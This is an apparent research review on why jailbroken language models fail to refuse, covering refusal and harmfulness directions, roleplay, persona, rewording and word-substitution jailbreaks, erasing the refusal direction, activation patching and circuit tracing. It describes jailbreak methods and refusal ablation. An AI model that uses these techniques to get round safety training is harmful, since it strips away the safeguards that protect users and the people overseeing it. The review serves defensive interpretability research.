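Remapping alone doesn't explain why the model fails to refuse. Researchers measure harmfulness and refusal separately in the hidden states to find out whether a model registered a request as forbidden before answering it. In some kinds of jailbreak, the model still registers the harm. Nobody seems to have published these measurements for prompts that use one word in place of another, so the finding may not apply to the "zebra" case.

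### Directions as differences between averages

Researchers can find a direction for harmfulness by fitting a probe, but there is a simpler way. They run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract one average from the other. For layer $\ell$ and token $t$, this difference of means is

$$r^{(\ell,t)} = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} h^{(\ell,t)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0} h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$$

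where $D_1$ is the set of harmful prompts, $D_0$ the set of harmless ones, and $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$ the hidden state for prompt $x$.

Suppose a model refuses to give cake recipes but gives bread recipes, and its hidden states have two numbers, one for "baking" and one for "forbidden". If cake requests average (0.8, 0.9) and bread requests average (0.8, 0.1), the direction is the difference between those averages, (0, 0.8). Baking cancels out because its average is the same in both groups. If the harmless group were instead questions about the weather, with an average of (0, 0.1), the direction would be (0.8, 0.8), and a bread request would score more than half as high as a cake request. The direction measures whatever separates the two groups, which may not be what the researchers intended to measure.

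Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. When they erased it from the hidden states, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, erasing it from a hidden state $h$ gives

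$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

This sets the state's component along the direction to zero and leaves the rest alone.

Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions only from tokens after the user's instruction. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The team chose among the candidates by testing how each affected the model's behaviour, not how well it separated the two groups of prompts. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a standard their own probe doesn't yet meet.

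The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm rather than refusal. Their prompts couldn't settle this, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by the model's behaviour, subtracting the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the others, this gives almost the same groups as sorting by harm.

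The claim that refusal has a single direction also needs some qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and found that they had distinct directions. Yet steering along any of these directions led to a similar trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. This may mean that a model represents different reasons for refusing separately but acts on them in the same way.

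### The early view of jailbreaks

Ball and colleagues' *Understanding Jailbreak Success* was an early argument for harmfulness suppression. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) also credits a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues with linking jailbreak success to shifts in hidden states.

A direction meant to measure harmfulness may also measure refusal. Suppose harmfulness and refusal have perpendicular unit directions $u$ and $v$, and researchers unknowingly measure the mixture $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. A harmful request with a component of 1 along each scores about 1.41. If a jailbreak removes only the refusal component, the score falls to about 0.71. The researchers would conclude that the request now looked half as harmful, although its harmfulness component hadn't changed.

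Zhang and colleagues write that if the jailbreak weakens the model's representation of harm, the model needs more or better safety data. If the representation is intact but the model fails to use it, developers should instead repair the connection between the representation and refusal.

### Harmfulness at the request, refusal after it

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests where the two come apart. The model that refuses cake recipes might wrongly refuse a question about washing a cake tin, and it might wrongly answer a cake request that its training didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues collected real examples of both errors, all of them plainly worded instructions without jailbreaks. They then compared each hidden state $h$ with the average for correctly refused harmful requests, $\mu_1$, and the average for correctly answered harmless ones, $\mu_0$:

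$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_1) - \cos(h, \mu_0)$$

The score is positive if the state is more like those of refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the instruction, the score reflected whether a request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were still closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last token of the template, just before the reply, the score reflected whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues checked every template token and the last three tokens of the instruction, and only the instruction's final token sorted both kinds of error by harmfulness in every model.

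Similar vocabulary might explain part of this. A harmful request that the model answers probably shares many words with those it refuses, so their hidden states could be similar even if the model doesn't judge whether either is harmful. But the harmless requests that the model wrongly refused still fell into the harmless group. If they contain alarming words, as the question about the cake tin does, this explanation is less likely.

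Zhao and colleagues had a further reason to look at the template: the models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction. Refusal therefore seems to form at those tokens, at least in some cases. They point out that the clustering alone can't establish this, because the model might already represent the harm incorrectly by the time it reaches the template.

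They also found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions vary less. A direction averaged over many kinds of harm may therefore fit any one kind poorly, including the kind in the zebra request.

### Asking the model whether a cake is harmful

Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals can't show that the directions differ. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) added a harm direction throughout the input and found no setting that restored refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones. At the best setting, the model refused 83% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones. More refusals of harmless requests are what we should expect if the direction represents harm, because adding it should make those requests look harmful to the model. The paper instead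 takes the result as evidence against a clean causal role for the direction.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which registering harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. In their harmless example, they tell the model that the user wants to make a cake and ask whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, and it normally answers "No".

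| Request in the question | Change to the hidden states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (a cake) | None | "No" |
| Harmless (a cake) | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Harmless (a cake) | Add refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | "No" |

The change from "No" to "Certainly" is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something other than refusal, because a direction that only produced refusals would not make the model answer yes.

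The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret because "No", the correct answer for the cake request, is also a word of refusal. The model may have answered "No" because it still classified the request as harmless, or because the direction made "No" more likely regardless of that classification. The result for the harmful request supports the second explanation, since the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to an incorrect "No". In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the direction mostly carries the signal to output refusal words, and that this may be shallower than deciding to decline.

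A variant could separate the two readings by asking the model whether the request is safe, so that "No" means harmful. If the refusal direction only promotes the word "No", the model should then call the cake harmful too.

On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Some of the difference may be because the researchers took the directions from different tokens, but the question about the cake shows that the directions also have different effects.

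Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions can weaken its refusals without stopping it from recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal inside such models remained largely unchanged.

A model can represent a good reason to decline a request and still answer it, even when no one is trying to mislead the model. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* gave models harmless tasks that have no answer, such as computing the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction separated possible tasks from impossible ones, yet the models often answered the impossible ones. The paper attributes this to a failure to connect the signal with refusal.

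### Which jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact

Zhao and colleagues applied their measurements to jailbreaks that add meaningless text, try to persuade the model, or wrap the request in a template. The refusal signal fell overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of the prompts. In their conference slides, they state more broadly that the models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful but don't refuse them, which is a less accurate summary. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal still detected 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion.

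Roleplay gives a clearer case, because Chowdhury and colleagues compared matched requests. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They put both into the same roleplay and measured the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, which cancels out whatever the roleplay adds to both.

They then compared this difference with the one for the same requests without the roleplay. If $r$ is the difference without it and $\delta$ the difference with it, the share of the original contrast that remains is

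$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. For example, if the original difference is (2, 0) and the roleplay changes it to (1.8, 0.5), then $\rho$ is 0.9. If it becomes (0.4, 1), $\rho$ is only 0.2, even though the groups still differ in another direction.

In three model families, the contrast stayed strong at the request and weakened at the template tokens that open the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues also compared roleplays that prevented refusal with ones that failed to, which many studies of successful jailbreaks don't do. The contrast before the reply was stronger when the model still refused, so the weakening is associated with the outcome and isn't just an effect of adding a story. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusal.

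This fits quite well with the model recognizing harm without refusing. But the contrast is an average over a group of requests, so it could stay high if the model registered the harm strongly in most of them but not in a few.

*HARC* compares three other jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, using directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Like Zhao and colleagues, the researchers read harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal in the template. Together with the roleplay results, their readings at a late layer look like this:

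| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness at the request | Refusal before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Largely intact | Weakened |
| Assigned persona (*HARC*) | Intact | Suppressed |
| Reworded request (*HARC*) | Below that of harmless prompts | Active |
| Request disguised as code (*HARC*) | Close to that of harmless prompts | Close to that of harmless prompts |

So the harm signal survived when the jailbreak changed the model's role but left the request stated plainly, and it disappeared or reversed when the jailbreak changed the wording of the request itself. The zebra request belongs with the second group because it doesn't contain the word "cake". If it behaves like a request disguised as code, the harmfulness reading at the end of the prompt should be low, which would be evidence against the idea that the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse.

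*HARC* attributes the negative scores for reworded requests to wording that resembles educational or safety material. Rewording can also change what the user is asking for, and if the new request is less harmful, a lower score is correct.

The reversal is less certain on Qwen-2.5-7B than on Llama. For reworded requests on Qwen, *HARC* reports moderate to high readings of both harmfulness and refusal at one layer, but it describes their harmfulness as negative in its comparison across layers. The two analyses use different measures, which may explain the conflict.

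*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral, unrelated instructions made several models refuse harmful requests less often. It also found evidence that the added text shifted the geometry of refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. The baking sentences before a zebra request might therefore reduce refusal partly because they are extra text, whether or not they change what "zebra" means. A fair comparison would put unrelated text of the same length before a plain request for a cake.

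### Harm signals during the answer

A model that misses the harm in a prompt may notice it in its own words. *HARC* tests this by averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of a reply. To get harmful replies for comparison, the researchers erased the refusal direction so that the model answered. They then computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal:

$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

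Each $\bar h$ is the average over replies of one kind. The refusal direction here compares refusals with harmful answers to the same kind of request, so the request's topic should largely cancel out.

When jailbreaks used personas or rewording, both signals were about as strong in the replies as in ordinary harmful replies. When requests were disguised as code, the signals were weaker but still different from those in harmless replies. *HARC* concludes that the model "knows what it is producing" but fails to use that knowledge to refuse.

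That wording is stronger than the measurement supports. A harmful reply will have hidden states similar to those of other harmful replies, so the signal may partly reflect the topic. In the zebra example, "flour" and "frosting" would make the reply resemble other cake recipes even if the model hadn't worked out that "zebra" meant "cake". The signal shows that information about harm is available during the answer, but not that the model had this information when it began.

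The researchers then trained models to connect the two signals. For a harmful prompt, the added training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the hidden states with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is a target value. The penalty disappears once both reach the target. With a target of 0.5, a prompt with readings of 0.6 and 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it because refusal is too weak. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive reading. The researchers used the same method on the replies, and also trained the model directly to write refusals.

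Across four jailbreak methods, the average share of harmful answers fell from 43% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusal rates fell from 11% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9% to 2.6% on Qwen. The models' general ability hardly changed.

Ordinary refusal training on the same data explains much of the improvement. By itself, it reduced harmful answers to 16% on Llama and 26% on Qwen, but it also made the models refuse 24% and 34% of the harmless requests. Connecting the signals therefore mainly helped the models refuse harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones. This suggests the harmfulness signal is specific enough to guide refusal, though the training may also have changed the models in other ways.

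Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to fix. *HARC* explains that the training can only strengthen an existing signal, and these prompts produced almost none. If the same is true of the zebra request, this kind of training would help only if researchers first got the model to register the cake.

### The order of layers and the order of tokens

Yona and colleagues' evidence for the timing account combines measurements from different tokens. They decoded the hidden state of the substitute word at layer 12, the best layer for controlling refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But Arditi and colleagues' method takes refusal directions from the template tokens after the instruction.

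The difference matters because each layer can use only what the layer before it produced. A template token at layer 12 can therefore use only what "zebra" contained up to layer 11, so if "zebra" doesn't acquire the meaning "cake" until layer 20, the template token can't have got that meaning from it by layer 12. To this extent, the order of layers supports the timing account.

However, the template token can also attend directly to "oven", "frosting" and the earlier uses of "zebra", so it can contain information that the user wants a cake before the last "zebra" changes. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the original word appeared 15 layers earlier at "a" than at the substitute word. The same information can thus appear at quite different layers in different tokens, and a reading at one token is weak evidence of when the information reaches another.

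A template token can also pick up the meaning from "zebra" after layer 12 and contribute to a refusal then. The timing account rules this out only if layer 12 already determines whether the model refuses, and the success of an intervention doesn't establish that. Arditi and colleagues test a direction by erasing it throughout the model, not just at the layer it came from. A direction from layer 12 may work best because it captures refusal most cleanly. Adding a direction in a middle layer may also work well because many later layers can still act on it.

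Layer 12 may not be a good place to measure refusal separately from harmfulness. In *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and separated in later layers, most clearly between layers 20 and 28. An intervention at layer 12 may therefore change how harmful the model represents the request to be, as well as whether it refuses. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the two directions differed through most of the network and their similarity had no such peak, so the same layer number doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

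The timing account can also apply to tokens instead of layers. *HARC* argues that signals of harm return during the reply but come too late to change its course. However, versions of the model trained to connect the signals only in the prompt or only in the reply reduced harmful answers about as much as the full method did. If training on the reply can produce this improvement, a late signal isn't necessarily too late. The original model may not have learned to stop once it had begun. The comparison doesn't settle the point, because direct training on refusals might explain some of the improvement in all versions.

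A direct test would measure harmfulness and refusal in the template after every layer, for a zebra request and for a plain cake request. If the timing account is right, the harm signal should appear at a later layer for the zebra request than for the cake request, but still early enough to affect refusal in the zebra requests that the model refuses. Finding the signal in the template at layer 12 in a request that the model answered would be strong evidence against the timing account.

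### Directions that reverse during a conversation

All of these measurements rely on a direction meaning the same thing in every context. Researchers usually find the harmfulness direction using short, plainly worded requests, then apply it to long, strange prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this can give badly wrong results.

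They studied factuality, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model. They wrote yes-or-no questions, put each possible answer into the model's mouth, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones by the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". Their margin score adds up how much higher the true answers score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. One question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3, and the probe now scores the false answer as more factual.

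Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two examples, the margin became negative. A direction for ethics, found the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals with more noise. The directions may have represented which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversations is usually the true or ethical one.

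To rule out this explanation, they retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples added, so that it had to recognise true answers in both settings. The new probe still failed in some conversations. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, and in another, a chatbot praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as those about basic science.

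The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The researchers replayed these conversations from scripts as if Gemma had written them. A conversation that Gemma did write had similar effects. In a script where two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin moved partway back when a user asked the model to review the chakra conversation and the model criticised its own answers.

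Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as the model adapting its representations to the role it is playing, rather than as a change in its beliefs. Their results with fiction support this. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly labelled as a story, hardly affected the readings. A story about a language model becoming conscious affected them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

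The reversal also affected attempts to control the model. With no earlier text, adding another direction, found at the token before the answer, to the hidden states made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. In the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely, so a direction that works in one long context can fail in another.

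The study covers only a few conversations and concepts. Its main readings come from the answer token, after the model has received the answer, so they can't show what caused the model to answer as it did. The effect was clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. This difference may reflect how well a model follows a long context as much as its size.

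### Harmfulness probes in an unusual context

A prompt that repeatedly uses "zebra" for "cake" is deliberately unusual. A low harmfulness score from a probe on the final request may mean that the model failed to register the cake as forbidden, or that the context changed how the model represents forbidden things. A high score is also inconclusive, because the harmfulness direction can shift so that harmless requests in that context score high too.

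This objection affects some of the jailbreak results more than others. He and colleagues' probe may have labelled some hidden states safe only because the direction had changed. The same explanation may also apply to the negative readings for reworded requests in *HARC*. Chowdhury and colleagues, however, compare harmful and harmless requests within the same roleplay, and would have seen a negative $\rho$ if the direction had reversed. They found that the contrast at the request remained strong.

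That result may be compatible with the reversals in Gemma, even though both studies involve roleplay. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the user's request, while Lampinen and colleagues measured answers that the model was supposed to have given. A role might change which answers the model represents as correct without changing how it represents what the user wants. This explanation needs testing, since the studies also used different models and concepts.

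Researchers have to check a probe on the topic under discussion in the new context. For the zebra prompt, that means testing it on a plain request for a cake and a plain request for bread, each placed after the same baking sentences. If the probe can't tell those requests apart, its score for "zebra" means little. Researchers often use familiar examples instead. They might put the baking sentences before an openly harmful request on another subject and see whether the score is still high. That isn't enough, because Lampinen and colleagues found that general facts kept their usual scores in the same conversations that reversed the scores for the topic under discussion.

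The baking sentences may have a weaker effect than the conversations did, since they don't give the model a role or script its replies. In this respect they are more like the labelled stories. But the model has to adopt the new usage of "zebra" to answer correctly, whereas it could treat the story about the sun as irrelevant to the next question.

Comparing matched requests would avoid much of the problem. Researchers could write two sets of baking sentences that are as alike as possible, with "zebra" standing for "cake" in one and "bread" in the other, and end both by asking how to make a zebra. In the imagined model that refuses only cakes, the average difference between the two runs would show what the model had registered about the forbidden meaning. Researchers could compare this with the difference between plain cake and bread requests by calculating $\rho$ at "zebra" and in the template.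 A value near 1 at "zebra" and near 0 in the template would support recognition without refusal. Intermediate values at both would fit the mixture account. If $\rho$ were near 0 at both but the two runs differed strongly along another direction, the model would have distinguished the two meanings in a way that an ordinary harmfulness probe would miss.

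## What happens when hidden states are changed

Finding "cake" or a harm signal in a hidden state shows only that the information is there. Two models could have the same hidden state at "zebra" after layer 20, even if the later layers respond to the "cake" part in only one of them. Decoding layer 20 would give the same result for both models, but activation patching can reveal the difference.

The method takes three runs, which *PatchLens* illustrates with two harmless prompts. In the first two runs, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, researchers run the Colosseum prompt again but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.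 *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this operation an interchange intervention, and notes that some papers also use "activation patching" for other kinds of change.

A property can be easy to read from a model's hidden states in layers where changing it does not affect the output. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied one such property: whether a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" is something the model should carry out or only text it should summarise. A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B scored real commands above mere text about 92% of the time, even when the formatting was misleading. The researchers then swapped the values along the direction for this property between pairs of prompts that called for different tools. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82 to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22.

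However, a patch can fail even if the model uses the information. Yu and colleagues changed the hidden state only at the last token before the choice. After a change in an early layer, later layers can still retrieve the original information from the rest of the prompt.

### Restoring refusal with a few changes

Kumar and Ahuja used patching to explain individual jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, compares a plain request, which the model refuses, with a jailbreak version, which it answers. It then searches for a small number of changes to the jailbreak run's hidden states that make the model refuse again.

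Each change affects one feature at one token. A feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

LOCA measures the gap between the model's predictions for the first word of its answer in the two runs. For each token $i$ and feature direction $v$, it estimates how a change would affect that gap:

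$$d(i,v) = (g_i \cdot v)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i)\cdot v\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the token's state in the jailbreak run, $h_i^{\text{plain}}$ is the state of a matching token in the plain request, and $g_i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the gap changes with $h_i$. Suppose a "forbidden request" feature is at 0.9 in a plain request for a cake and 0.2 in the jailbreak, and the gap shrinks by 2 for each unit the feature increases. The estimate is then −2 × 0.7 = −1.4. LOCA makes the change with the lowest estimate, recalculates all the estimates and repeats this up to 20 times. Because it chooses each change by its own estimated effect, the resulting set is small but not necessarily the smallest.

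Refusal returned on all four models, though at different depths:

| Model | Layer at which refusal returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Early layers, and in all cases at layer 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Generally by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |

Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, usually failed even after 20 changes. But these results count an answer as a refusal based only on whether its first word matches that of the original refusal. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the refusal and the jailbreak answer already began with the same word, so a match there is weak evidence of refusal. For 50 Llama jailbreaks, the researchers also used a classifier to judge complete answers after 20 changes, and LOCA again did better than the other methods.

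The most effective tokens to change depended on the layer. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's prompt, and it changed punctuation about as often as words. By layer 15 it mostly changed the template tokens after the prompt. The same failure to refuse can therefore appear to come from the user's prompt at one layer and from the template at another. If "zebra" causes the failure, changing its hidden state should work best in early layers, before other tokens have taken in information from it.

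One control experiment makes such a result harder to interpret. LOCA has to pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, and random pairing within the user's text worked about as well as pairing by order or similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a refused request carry similar safety information. If so, inserting the state of almost any word in "how do I make a cake" at "zebra" might restore refusal. The restored refusal would show that the inserted state signalled a forbidden request, but not that "zebra" had lacked the meaning "cake".

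In their case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that gave Llama a special role. They made the model refuse by changing its hidden states at a few tokens, none of which was a word naming the forbidden thing. At layer 11, refusal took two changes, one strengthening a feature for harmful requests at a template token and one at a punctuation mark, weakening a feature for requests to write computer code. At layer 3, it took five changes, four at punctuation marks or template tokens and one at part of a word in the jailbreak's instructions.

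This is evidence against explaining every jailbreak by a change in one word's meaning. It isn't evidence against remapping in the zebra case, because this jailbreak stated its request openly and had no substitute word. The two sets of changes also show that a set can restore refusal without matching what the jailbreak altered. Some of the feature labels are doubtful too. The last change at layer 3 strengthened a feature that seemed to represent harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

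### A jailbreak traced through one answer

The most thoroughly traced case of a possible misreading involves Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers studied a jailbreak that didn't contain the forbidden word but gave the model what it needed to produce it. The model wrote the word, then a sentence on how to make the thing it named, and only then objected.

The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from features similar to those in LOCA. They used it to graph how features strengthened or weakened one another in producing a particular word of the answer. They then tested parts of the graph by changing features in the model itself.

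In the graph for a plain request, features for "cake" combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a cake. These activated features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. In the jailbreak, this chain had no starting point. Several separate processes each made part of the word "cake" more likely, and their contributions combined only in the output. As far as the graph shows, the model hadn't formed the concept "cake" before it wrote the word.

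After that, the model could read "cake" in its own answer, but it still didn't refuse. Two features plausibly related to harm responded to the word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels in the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model represented the topic but hadn't connected it to the request to make something. To test this, they took a feature for making a cake and strengthened it at that word to ten times the level it reached later in the answer. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening general "cake" features raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

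After the model wrote "To make a cake", the features for making one rose to roughly 80% of their level in the plain request. The model now represented the harmful request, but it had only about a 5% chance of breaking off and refusing. Slightly later, it had about a 30% chance of avoiding the instructions within the same sentence. Once it named the first ingredient, it very probably kept listing ingredients until the end of the sentence or clause. Features for the start of a new sentence then combined with those for harmful requests to produce "However" and an objection.

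The researchers attribute the delay to competition between refusing and finishing a grammatical sentence, but their graph shows only part of the cause. When they switched off the new-sentence features and kept the attention weights fixed, the model mostly refused directly, but it continued to comply when they let the attention weights change as well. The method doesn't trace how the model computes those weights. Anthropic also cautions that the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts.

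The model has therefore misread the request at the end of the prompt, then recognizes it partway through the answer but doesn't refuse. If the jailbreak had remapped the word, "zebra" would mean "cake" before the model started its answer, but in the Haiku case the concept came from the answer itself.

Yona and colleagues' decodings suggest that word substitution differs from the Haiku case, since the original word was already decodable in the prompt. But the Haiku results also show that a model can represent a topic without identifying the request. With word substitution, a model might represent "cake" at "zebra" without connecting it to "how to make". That would explain the missing refusal without requiring an early check, and decoding single words can't rule it out.

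The models' answers also differed. Haiku wrote the forbidden word, whereas ChatGPT kept writing "zebra" in its recipe. A model that had misread the zebra request would have to recognise the cake from flour and frosting, which might take longer.

A follow-up weakens the explanation of Haiku's refusals. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Chen and Lindsey (2025) traced the model's refusal of the same request in a different disguise. They found no features for making the forbidden thing that contributed to this refusal, and write that this "appears to contradict" the earlier account. When they replaced "make" with a harmless verb, so that the prompt asked how to recognise the thing, the model still declined to explain how to create it.

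So a model can sometimes refuse without identifying the request to make something. The wording of a refusal is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In Chen and Lindsey's graph, the opening "I do not provide" led the model to name something it would refuse, and it named an act the user hadn't mentioned.

They also found that some feature labels were misleading. A feature that seemed to stand for making the forbidden thing responded more strongly to a username containing the word than to a plain request for instructions. The dataset researchers used to illustrate the features was too narrow to reveal this. A feature for "making a zebra" would need similar checks before anyone used it as evidence that the model understood the request.

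### Swap tests on redefined words

No one appears to have published a swap test on the substitute word in a jailbreak. In the closest experiment, Wang (2026, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*) gave models explicit definitions using harmless words, such as "doctor means forest", and measured how much the old meaning interfered.

In Wang's test, adapted here to the zebra example, the prompt defines "zebra" as "cake" and asks for a related word. The score is the log probability of "cake" minus that of "stripes", a word that fits the old meaning. A neutral prompt defines a word with few associations, such as "item", as "cake" and asks the same question. In all 11 model settings, the average score was lower for the familiar word than for the neutral one, so the old meaning still competed with the new one.

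Wang then copied hidden states from the neutral prompt into the other prompt in five models with one to two billion parameters. This part used only antonyms, such as "small means big". If $M$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two candidate answers, the share of the lost preference that a patch restores is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

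For example, if the difference is 2 with "zebra", 6 with "item" and 5 after patching, $R$ is 0.75.

Patching three tokens together restored nearly everything, with $R$ between 0.92 and 1.06. The three were the redefined word in the definition, its new meaning in the definition, and the redefined word in the question. At the same layer, no single token did as well, and the best pair gave an $R$ between 0.59 and 0.89. The best pair was always the two occurrences of the redefined word, without the new meaning ("cake" in the zebra example). The new-meaning token is the same in both prompts, so its state can differ only because of the surrounding context.

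These results suggest that a new meaning can depend on several tokens. Patching only the last "zebra" might leave a cake recipe intact even if the model had remapped the word. But Wang tested which states reduce interference from an old meaning, which isn't quite the same as testing where the new meaning is. In early layers, patching the redefined word is also nearly the same as replacing it in the prompt.

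When Wang replaced the state of the new meaning with one from an unrelated definition, $R$ fell in all 142 cases. As Wang acknowledges, the unrelated definition usually contained a different word, which weakens this control. Replacing the state for "cake" with one for "river" would lower $R$ whether or not the original state connected "cake" to "zebra".

Another experiment shows that a model may not apply a new meaning at the word itself. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the weekdays had a new order and asked which day followed a given one. They then replaced the hidden state of that day with the state of another day from the same context. Gemma 4 31B always answered with the day that followed the inserted one, using the new order when the prompt stated one and the normal order when it didn't. A random vector of the same size as the real state produced that answer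 only at chance, about 14%.

The day's own hidden state still reflected the normal order. The new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. David and Fomin conclude that the model carries the day's identity forward and applies the context's order to it.

A model could treat "zebra" similarly, keeping the animal meaning in that token's hidden state and applying the rule "zebra stands for cake" later. It would then understand the request perfectly without remapping the word. Under this possibility, late lookup, replacing one "zebra" state with another would change nothing, just as under misreading.

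Model size also matters. The clean result appeared in Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Smaller models in these families responded to patches only in early layers, often under just one of the two orders, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't form the new order at all. Yona and colleagues' Patchscopes measurement used a closely related model, also with 8 billion parameters. A negative result from a swap test on that model might therefore be weak evidence about larger ones.

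### A swap test for "zebra" and "cake"

The main test can use the matched prompts suggested earlier for measuring harm signals. In one prompt "zebra" stands for "cake", and in the other it stands for "bread". A third prompt also asks how to make a zebra, but after ordinary sentences about the savannah.

Researchers would move the last "zebra" state from the bread prompt into the cake prompt, and vice versa. This is a better test than using only the savannah prompt, because the bread and cake prompts are both about baking. If the recipe changes from cake to bread, the state must have carried more than the general topic. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes this two-way exchange for ordinary ambiguous words, layer by layer. One of its measures is the share of the ten most likely next words that match the context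 the state came from.

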